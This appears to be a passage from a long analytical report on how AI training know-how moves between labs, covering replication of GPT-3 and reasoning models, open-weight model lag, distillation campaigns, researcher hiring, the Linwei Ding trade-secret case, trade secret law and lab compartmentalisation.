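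Interpreting the tests is harder. OpenAI could extrapolate roughly how well GPT-4.5 would predict text, but not what it would be able to do. One team member said the finished model had subtle abilities nobody had anticipated. For Tülu 3, Lambert's colleagues compared about 1,000 checkpoints on roughly ten tests. Lambert says frontier labs use hundreds of tests and are far from knowing how best to make these comparisons. When a checkpoint improves at mathematics but gets worse at following instructions, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and which score to believe if one of the tests is unreliable.

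### A few lines of code

In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He was asking the US government for more help against industrial espionage.

The figure is plausible. A code change that saves 10% of the cost of a $1 billion run is worth $100 million, however short it is. For example, a small fix to Solar Open's mismatched number format made training 13.7% faster, which cuts training time by about 12%. If cost depended only on time, that would save roughly $120 million on a $1 billion run, but less than $700,000 on a $5.6 million run. Such a secret is therefore worth most to a rival with a very large budget.

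The same example suggests that not every valuable line is worth stealing. A fix for a mismatch in one team's software is useless to a rival whose software has no such mismatch, but a better way to train any transformer would help any team that obtained it.

In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview from July 2024, Liang said, by contrast, that closed-source advantages are temporary and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, whose members "accumulate know-how" as they work. He added, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He was explaining why DeepSeek could give its models away, so he had as much reason to play down secrets as Amodei had to stress them.

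Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's best-known early invention, cut the memory needed by one part of a model to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A young researcher had the idea, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months getting it to work. Before DeepSeek published the method, a rival could have saved those months by stealing it. After publication, anyone could use it, and only what the team had learned by developing it remained exclusive to DeepSeek.

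Secrets also lose value as the rest of the field improves. Amodei said in the same talk that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, costs across the field fall by 10% about every four weeks. A single $100 million secret would therefore put a lab about a month ahead, and the lab would have to keep finding new ones to stay ahead. Liang's team is thus the more lasting advantage, though Amodei is right that the individual discoveries are worth protecting.

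But Liang later made the know-how sound less durable than he had in 2024. He reportedly told investors in 2026 that shortages of AI talent are temporary because people learn the work in two or three years. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also insisted that his staff are "regular people" who succeed through teamwork. If he is right, other companies could build similar teams, given a few years and enough chips to practise on.

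### Thirty choices that all have to be right

Porter pointed out in *What Is Strategy?*, a 1996 article on business competition, that a rival's chance of matching any one thing a successful company does is often less than 100%, so its chance of matching everything is much lower. Suppose a training recipe contains 30 independent choices. If a follower has a 95% chance of copying each one correctly, the chance of getting all 30 right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 74%.

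Small-scale tests can greatly reduce the problem. If engineers can test each choice separately on a small model, they need only 30 checks to find and correct mistakes. Even if the checks miss one mistake in ten, the error rate for each choice falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the whole recipe works about 86% of the time. But if mistakes in ten of the choices show up only at full scale, the chance of success is at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even if the engineers get the other 20 right. A failed full-scale run may also take weeks of computing without showing which of the ten was wrong.

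This calculation is too harsh because it assumes that one mistake ruins everything. Most training mistakes probably make a model somewhat worse or more expensive. If each wrong choice reduced efficiency by 3%, a follower who made one or two would lose about 5% and might never notice.

Choices that affect each other are harder to copy. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, built a mathematical model of companies that copy a more successful one. He varied how many choices make up a strategy and how strongly they affect each other, and left out the usual obstacles to copying. In model training, the best learning rate depends on how much data the model sees at each step. A follower whose chips have less memory may need to use less data per step, and the leader's learning rate could then work worse for it than one it chose itself.

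Thirty choices with two options each give 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Rivkin showed that as the number of choices grows, no known method can be relied on to find the best combination in a reasonable time. Companies that improved one choice at a time soon got stuck on a mediocre combination that no single change could improve. Those that tried to copy the leader's whole strategy suffered large penalties from small errors. This could explain why some strategies remain hard to match even when anyone can study them.

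Rivkin's results come from a model of companies, so they don't show how strongly the choices in AI training interact. Many of these choices seem to interact weakly, since engineers learn a lot by changing one thing at a time in small runs. A follower can also settle for a different combination that is nearly as good. Interactions between these choices matter most where small runs are a poor guide to large ones and a faulty combination might show up only on tens of thousands of GPUs.

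### Why five to ten people could retrain GPT-4

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. When Altman asked his guests how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI now knew and had, the answer was perhaps five to ten people. This was an estimate made in conversation, and it sounds as if nearly all the know-how had been built into the tools.

People inside OpenAI have software that has already trained larger models and monitoring that can tell a broken chip from a programming error. They also have the data and the results of years of experiments, including the failures. If something looks wrong, they can ask someone who has seen it before. The figure of five to ten people doesn't include those who built all this or who keep the clusters running.

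Another paper by Rivkin, *Reproducing knowledge* (2001), helps to explain why the same job would be so much harder outside the company. It compares a company repeating its own success with a rival trying to imitate it. Both succeed if the strategy is simple and both fail if it is extremely intricate, so the company's better information helps it most when the strategy is moderately complex.

Varying the number of choices in the 30-choice calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose insiders copy each choice correctly 99% of the time and outsiders 95%. With three choices, insiders reproduce the whole recipe 97% of the time and outsiders 86%. With 30 choices, insiders succeed 74% of the time and outsiders 21%. With 300, insiders succeed about 5% of the time and outsiders practically never. For OpenAI, retraining GPT-4 is probably in the middle range, where knowing the old recipe slightly better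 makes a big difference.

An outside team of ten could do a lot with today's open recipes, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is no longer hard for a well-funded company to match. But the outside team would have to build or adapt many of the tools that a team of ten at OpenAI would use. Similarly, Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the methods of Tülu 3, which took more than 20 people, but that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

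## How far behind are rivals, and what can they learn from outside?

Followers can now match GPT-4, so frontier labs care about how long their newest models stay ahead. Analysts usually measure this lead by taking a follower's best model, finding the first leading model that scored as well on the same tests, and counting the days between the two.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

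A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Several major open-weight models since 2024 have been about two to six months behind on release day, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 175 for Ergo.

Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar Epoch index for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on data from METR, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* pools about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

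| What the tests cover | Measured by | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, slightly older models | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

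A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI had tested, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

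### What the months leave out

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert guesses that Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the biggest reason Chinese labs stay so close to the frontier. Suppose a closed lab releases a model three months after finishing it, and a follower releases its own after a week. If the follower's release comes three months after the closed lab's release of an equal model, the follower finished its model almost six months after the closed lab did.

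Scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose makers prepared it for the tests. Lambert writes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that Z.ai's scores directly affect its share price. He doesn't think this makes GLM-5.3's results fake, but he expects the model to be narrower than its American rivals. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which could explain why the gap on them is about twice as large.

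Changing the tests can therefore greatly change a model's ranking. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, added real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions to its main index. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have America's large models pulled ahead again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. He thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed. This 18-point gap and Raschka's 93 days describe the same model in the same few weeks, but Raschka used a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

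A lag measured in months does not show how much computing power each side used, either. By Epoch AI's estimates, the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models has grown somewhat, while the lag in ability has stayed roughly constant. A company that stays four months behind with a tenth of the computing power may train models more efficiently than the company it follows. Lambert thinks this is probably true of Z.ai.

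### What reaches an outsider

Rivals can learn methods and settings from papers and technical reports, despite the omissions that Islam and Zaman counted. But leaders can learn from them too. Epoch AI points out that the labs with the most computing power can copy the others, especially when the others publish their models, so publication does not clearly favour followers.

Open weights include a finished model and its design, but rarely reveal how it was trained. They mainly help a follower by letting it skip pretraining and work on the later stages, which can add a lot. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, but did far more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. GLM-5.3 beat Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model three times its size, on many benchmarks. A rival could have started from the same kind of base, but it would also have needed the tasks and the skill to train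 on them.

Followers can buy some of those tasks as files, which give them the benefit of the seller's experience. Lambert reports that American data companies are selling reinforcement learning tasks to Chinese labs, possibly the same tasks that frontier labs use, though he is unsure how large the trade is.

Distillation lets rivals copy a model's behaviour by training their own models on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. All three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which let it use Claude as a judge in reinforcement learning.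 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company uses it to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. Still, the quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), while DeepSeek used about four billion to pass R1's skills to smaller models. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

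Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 83.9% on one set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. Distillation can transfer tacit skill, because the student model picks up habits from the teacher's answers that neither company's engineers could describe. But the follower's engineers do not learn how to produce those habits, so they have to return to the teacher for the next improvement. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that trained an Alibaba model on about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1, plus translations, and warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

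Even the news that something works can be very valuable to an outsider. A small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months, knowing the broad outline of Google DeepMind's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which became public on the same day as the team's own paper. The academic model scored 80.3% on the field's standard contest, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch's rough estimate it used about half as much computing power. The outline and the news that the design worked were enough to get close to AlphaFold 2's score, but the last ten points may have depended on details the team did not have.

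### The race to copy GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave other developers a good deal to work from, including the model's size, design and mixture of data, but OpenAI kept the weights and training code to itself. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how other developers came to have similar models. He counted a model as similar if its developer used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it, about a third of GPT-3's total, and examined nine cases in detail.

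Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the necessary research and engineering skills. The published details were evidently not enough by themselves. Two of the efforts he examined, Huawei's PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, never reached GPT-3's scale. Meta's OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3.

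Cottier also allowed for what he called multiple discovery, in which two developers reach the same result separately because both have read the same earlier work. This makes copying hard to measure. The developers of a model that appeared a year after GPT-3 may have built it because of OpenAI's paper, or they might have built it anyway.

### How long reasoning models stayed exclusive

Reasoning models show more clearly what rivals can learn from outside, because OpenAI disclosed so little about the first one. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. It said it had trained the model to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It released a few samples of the model's reasoning but showed users only a summary.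 It did not describe the algorithm, the training tasks or how it graded them.

Followers therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training produced it, and that spending more on it would help. They did not know whether o1 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, as a chess program does, or whether OpenAI had graded each step. DeepSeek tried versions of both, and its R1 paper lists them as failed attempts.

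DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. Its engineers took a version of their existing model, V3, that had only been pretrained, let it attempt problems, and rewarded it when the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model's score on the AIME mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for R1 the engineers began with a small set of well-written examples and added further stages of training.

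DeepSeek had a head start on part of the work behind R1, its reasoning model. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It showed a preview of its reasoning model that November and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier at release, which is exactly the time since o1-preview came out. OpenAI's real lead was probably longer because, as Epoch AI notes, it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI also repeats hearsay that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement.

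R1's method spread even faster once DeepSeek published it. Within days, a group at Berkeley used it to train a small model to play a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Reproducing the full result took longer, partly because DeepSeek released the weights but not its training data or code. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt at running GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model scored only 30% on AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same starting model. The ByteDance team reached 50% after four changes, including one to how training penalised overlong answers.

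The idea spread in days, but the performance took about two months to reproduce. The 17-point gap resembles the problem of where to place the TEA laser's capacitor, because in both cases the published description was correct but left out details that mattered. The ByteDance team published its changes, so the next group could start from 50%.

### Three explanations for a short gap

A gap of a few months could mean that know-how leaks, that followers can easily reinvent it, or that it matters less than computing power.

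If followers depend on leaks, their progress should depend on access to the leaders, and MiniMax's rush to Anthropic's new model is some evidence that it does. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside the developers' own engineering, algorithms, data and design. Lambert does not think distillation is the major factor, because a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

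A better test would be whether rivals catch up if the leaders slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides Chinese capability into a domestic share and an American share. A follower that relies on American models should slow down with the leaders, while one that relies on its own work should catch up. But the American share includes smuggled chips as well as distillation, purchased training tasks and returning staff, so even this test would not isolate know-how.

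If know-how is easy to reinvent, separate teams should reach similar results from very little information. The AlphaFold and R1 cases both fit this prediction. DeepSeek's failed attempts are the strongest evidence, because a company that had obtained OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to spend time on methods that did not work. However, DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some of their abilities indirectly.

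Reasoning models were also unusually easy to copy. The main idea could be stated briefly, a computer could mark the answers, and anyone could check the method on a small model. Followers would find it harder to reinvent a method whose benefit appears only on tens of thousands of chips, and knowing that it works would save them less work.

If computing power determines how far behind a lab is, the gaps should follow budgets. Epoch AI interprets the evidence this way, as Cottier did for GPT-3. It weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American labs has changed little, and thinks this is why the lag has changed little too. Amazon doesn't fit this view well. It has far more computing power than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was about three months behind Moonshot's best. Ergo may not be the best model Amazon could have released, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

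Labs also use computing power to gain know-how, which makes the two hard to separate. Epoch reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip much of this work if know-how leaked freely, and the experiments should need little computing power if know-how were easy to reinvent. A lab with ten times the chips can run many more experiments, so part of its apparent advantage in computing power is an advantage in learning.

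The two cybersecurity estimates and the private benchmarks suggest that followers find some abilities harder to match than their general scores imply. This fits the leak explanation, since followers may lack examples of these skills to copy. But it could equally mean that developers focus on the tests that investors and customers see. Experiments that hold computing power fixed and vary only what the copier knows would distinguish between these explanations better than any comparison between companies.

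The leaders may also be gaining know-how that no outsider could reinvent with more chips. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could come to dominate some kinds of work by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower can download a model or read a paper about the method, but it needs its own customers to collect such feedback.

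## What moves when engineers change labs or files are taken?

A follower that cannot learn enough from outside a leading lab can hire people who have worked there. Long stays by staff and students helped laboratories learn from one another how to build the TEA laser. Britain began its atomic bomb programme with more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, though it still needed five years to build a bomb. If AI know-how is mostly in people's heads, a company that hires from a leading lab should improve quickly, and hiring a whole team should help more. If most of it is written down, a thief with the right files should do about as well.

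### Three companies that hired from the leaders

| Company | People | Computing power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded 2021 | Seven founders who had worked at OpenAI | Modest at first, on $124 million raised by May 2021 | First version of Claude trained in spring 2022 |
| xAI, announced July 2023 | Elon Musk and 11 others from several labs | Undisclosed at first; 100,000 GPUs in late 2024 | Grok-1 after about four months, ahead of GPT-3.5 but well behind GPT-4 |
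| Meta, from summer 2025 | At least 16 researchers and engineers, 10 of them from OpenAI | Already very large, and later a gigawatt-scale data centre | A model close to the leaders in April 2026, but no lead since |

The founding of Anthropic came closest to a whole team changing labs. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, months after it published GPT-3. Dario Amodei had run research there, Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, which engineers use to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Meta released OPT-175B, its answer to GPT-3, that May. Meta had far more money, so the experience of Anthropic's people probably made a real difference, although Meta had given the job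 to a small team.

After the founders left, OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so enough expertise remained for their former colleagues to continue the work.

xAI recruited its founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, so they had not worked together as one team. They were much faster than Anthropic, but they also started two years later, when more of the recipe was public. Meta released its Llama 2 weights in the same month that Musk announced the company. xAI later built one of the world's largest clusters in Memphis. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put its Grok 4.5 at 54 points in July 2026, five behind OpenAI's best.

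Meta is the most informative case because it had plenty of chips before its hiring drive. The drive followed the departure of senior staff and a poor reception for Llama 4 (Reuters, 2025). Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to bring in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta also recruited at least 16 other scientists and engineers from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Among them were Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining at Google.

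The new group's first model, Muse Spark, arrived about nine months later. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth, behind one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had improved a lot in a short time, which it had not managed with its chips alone the year before.

But Meta has not overtaken the companies it hired from. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) had Meta tied for third among American labs, with 54 points on the firm's index against 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. After making the index harder in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 leading at 58. Meta's newest large model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Scores from the two versions can't be compared, but Moonshot's best model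 was a few points ahead of Meta's on both, and Moonshot had no comparable hiring drive.

### What money and machines confound

All of these companies made other changes besides hiring people. Meta has spent billions of dollars to staff and equip its new lab, as Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* when Muse Spark came out. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), its announcement of the larger model, Meta says that it began overhauling its AI work fourteen months earlier, that this included "rebuilding our stack from first principles", and that it trained the model at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. It attributes the model's better results on unfamiliar tasks to a larger, stronger base model, which depends mostly on computing power. The hires also came with new managers and new priorities. Published methods had improved too. DeepSeek had described how to train a reasoning model only months before the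 drive began.

The recruits could not lawfully bring their old employers' code, so they had to write new software, and they did it in months. They probably knew which parts to build first and what a healthy training run looked like. A rival with only published papers would have had to find that out.

Research on other professions suggests that such knowledge loses some of its value when people change employers. Boris Groysberg, a management scholar, studied star stock analysts on Wall Street and found that those who changed firms tended to do worse for years afterwards. Analysts who moved with their teammates fared better. Much of a star's performance had depended on colleagues and on the old firm's systems. Anthropic's founders moved together, while Meta mostly assembled individuals, so the difference in their results is consistent with Groysberg's finding, but the two companies differ in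 too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

A lab can also catch up without hiring from the leaders. Liang said in a 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. DeepSeek relied on young people from Chinese universities, let them learn on the job, and released R1 four months after o1-preview.

Researchers also keep moving between labs. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in 2026 after working at Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and by August he had joined Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Andrew Tulloch, another prominent researcher, had been waiting to leave Meta until it launched its new models (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). When people move this often, a good idea is unlikely to stay in one American lab for long. This may be one reason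 why, in July 2026, the three best models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other.

### What inside access is worth

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the value of being inside a lab. He asked how many months ahead he would need to see all public and semi-public information, including rumours, for it to be as useful to him as access to one AI company's private information. He settled on about two and a half months, close to the median answer of the company staff he asked.

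He was measuring usefulness for making AI safe, not for building a rival model. He put the most weight on how companies train models to behave well and how they deal with problems, then on early knowledge of what new models can do. He put the least on technical advances in design and algorithms, partly because he doubts that the companies have many important secrets left. He is also unusually well connected, so an engineer in another country who hears none of the gossip would gain more from inside access than he would.

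If a rival did gain two and a half months in training methods, it would save about 25% (1 − 4^(−2.5/12)) at the fourfold yearly fall in costs that Amodei described, or $250 million on a $1 billion run. Pay offers suggest a benefit on a similar scale. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million. At a company spending $10 billion a year on AI computing, a researcher who made that spending 1% more efficient would cover such a bonus in a year. But Meta was also paying for researchers' reputations, which attract other recruits, and to keep good people away from rivals.

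Shlegeris's estimate covers only information and leaves out other advantages of working in a lab, such as using its newest models. One reader replied that reading about all of a lab's experiments would teach less than running some and talking to the people who had run the others. The laser builders who learned from someone with "all the particulars" but no laser failed because of the same gap. Another reader pointed out that working in a lab can also mislead, because staff who are sure they hold the secret to some ability may ignore good work elsewhere.

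The value of access also changes over time. Shlegeris noted that a research effort that led to o1 existed inside OpenAI by November 2023, ten months before the company released the preview. He thinks competition has since shortened such delays, but expects them to grow again if one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it no longer needs to release models quickly.

### Two thousand pages from Google

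Linwei Ding's is the best-documented case of someone taking AI files without a team. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* sets out what prosecutors proved to the jury. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, while a software engineer at Google, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. He was also in talks to become technology chief of one Chinese start-up, and then founded another. In November 2023 he pitched his own company on a stage in Beijing, as The Wire China (2026) describes. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned.

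In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stand. He found that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

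The files described the design of Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and its systems built on GPUs. They also covered the network cards that link the machines, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

The files alone would not be enough to copy the TPU. A company would also need chip designers, a factory able to make such advanced chips, and its own version of the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip. Software that coordinates thousands of chips usually depends on the owner's other systems for storage, scheduling and monitoring, which would still be at Google. And when a job failed, the receiver could not ask the Google engineer who had seen that failure before.

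The files on GPU systems would probably have been more useful, because other companies can buy GPUs and many already run them. Even a team that copied nothing could learn which designs Google had settled on, what speeds to aim for and which problems to expect. Fuchs's papers helped the Soviets in this way. A company that already ran large clusters would benefit most, because its engineers would understand why each choice mattered and could ignore the ones that depended on Google's other systems. A small start-up might tie itself to a complicated design it did not understand, as Pakistan did with Khan's stolen plans.

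We can't tell from Ding's case how much the files were worth, because he was arrested before anyone could see what he would do with them. There is no public sign that his company built the supercomputer he had promised. Most customers also wouldn't need to steal the design to use the chips, since Google rents out TPUs through its cloud service.

### What trade secret law protects

American law treats files and skills differently. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, or who discloses or uses it without permission. It is lawful to work out the same information independently or by taking apart a product. Courts also usually let employees use the general skill and experience they gained in one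 job at the next.

A company that sues must therefore say what the secret was and show that someone took it. This is practical for a folder of source code but nearly impossible for the habit of investigating rare crashes, or for knowledge the company does not know it has.

xAI's lawsuits show how much evidence a court wants. In 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI itself. It accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI had accused two of them of stealing source code while they were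 talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* notes, it did not claim that the recruiter had told them to.

xAI tried again, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his previous work. In June Lin dismissed that version too, this time for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning as being that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. By mid-July xAI had given notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI had asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Four days before OpenAI's request, Apple had filed a trade secrets case of its own against OpenAI.

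These rulings still allow engineers to share a lot of know-how in conversation. They also make it hard to protect the short, valuable secrets that Amodei worries about. An engineer who passes on a few lines of code from memory may well be breaking the law, but leaves no downloaded file as evidence, and the new employer could plausibly have discovered the same thing itself.

### Rules on changing jobs

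The simplest way to keep know-how from reaching a rival is to stop the people who have it from working there. California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, hardly allows this. Since 1872 its law has voided nearly all contracts that stop people from working in their profession, including non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or starting a rival. Since 2024 the state has also refused to enforce such clauses signed elsewhere. A researcher can therefore leave one San Francisco lab and start at another within days.

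The economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer industry workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley, and in California's other computer clusters, than in clusters in other states. They did not find the same pattern in other Californian industries. The law therefore seems to matter most where rivals are close together and new knowledge is valuable, as in AI.

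Employers elsewhere have more power over departing staff. British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable, and British companies often put departing staff on "garden leave", paid but not working. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some British staff. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and others who know secrets, if the employer pays compensation.

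A year of garden leave would make most of a researcher's secrets stale, since at Amodei's rate the field would overtake them within months. It would erode skills, such as choosing which experiments to trust, much less. Garden leave is therefore better at protecting recipes than at keeping skill from a rival. It also puts the company that imposes it at a disadvantage in hiring, because good researchers may prefer an employer they are free to leave.

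Like California law, federal trade secret law does not let a judge simply forbid a former employee from taking a new job. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can order the person not to disclose a secret, but any conditions on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows.

### Walls inside the lab

A lab that cannot stop people from leaving can limit what each of them knows. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic shares its efficiency gains only with staff who need to know about them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared offices, and that the company had moved some of its technology onto computers with no internet connection.

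Limiting which documents employees can open does more than monitoring to stop theft by someone with legitimate access. According to the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. To prevent much of the loss, Google would have had to keep him from opening the documents.

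But the same limits reduce what the lab can learn from its own staff. In an open group of 500 people, 124,750 pairs could compare notes. If managers divide them into ten closed groups of 50, only 12,250 pairs can, or about a tenth. Anyone who leaves then knows roughly a tenth as much, but someone with an odd result is also roughly a tenth as likely to meet the colleague who can explain it.

At Los Alamos, General Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, but Oppenheimer insisted on a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions could discuss the laboratory's problems. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, later described a group of army technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they began improving the method themselves. He said they had done three problems in the previous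 nine months and then did nine in three months. Feynman liked a good story, so the figures may be exaggerated, and he had also taken over the group, so the explanation was not the only change. Still, a roughly ninefold difference is hard to dismiss.

A modern lab has similar problems. Few people on the GPT-4.5 team voted for the correct explanation of the crashes during training, and a team half the size might not have included anyone who suggested it.

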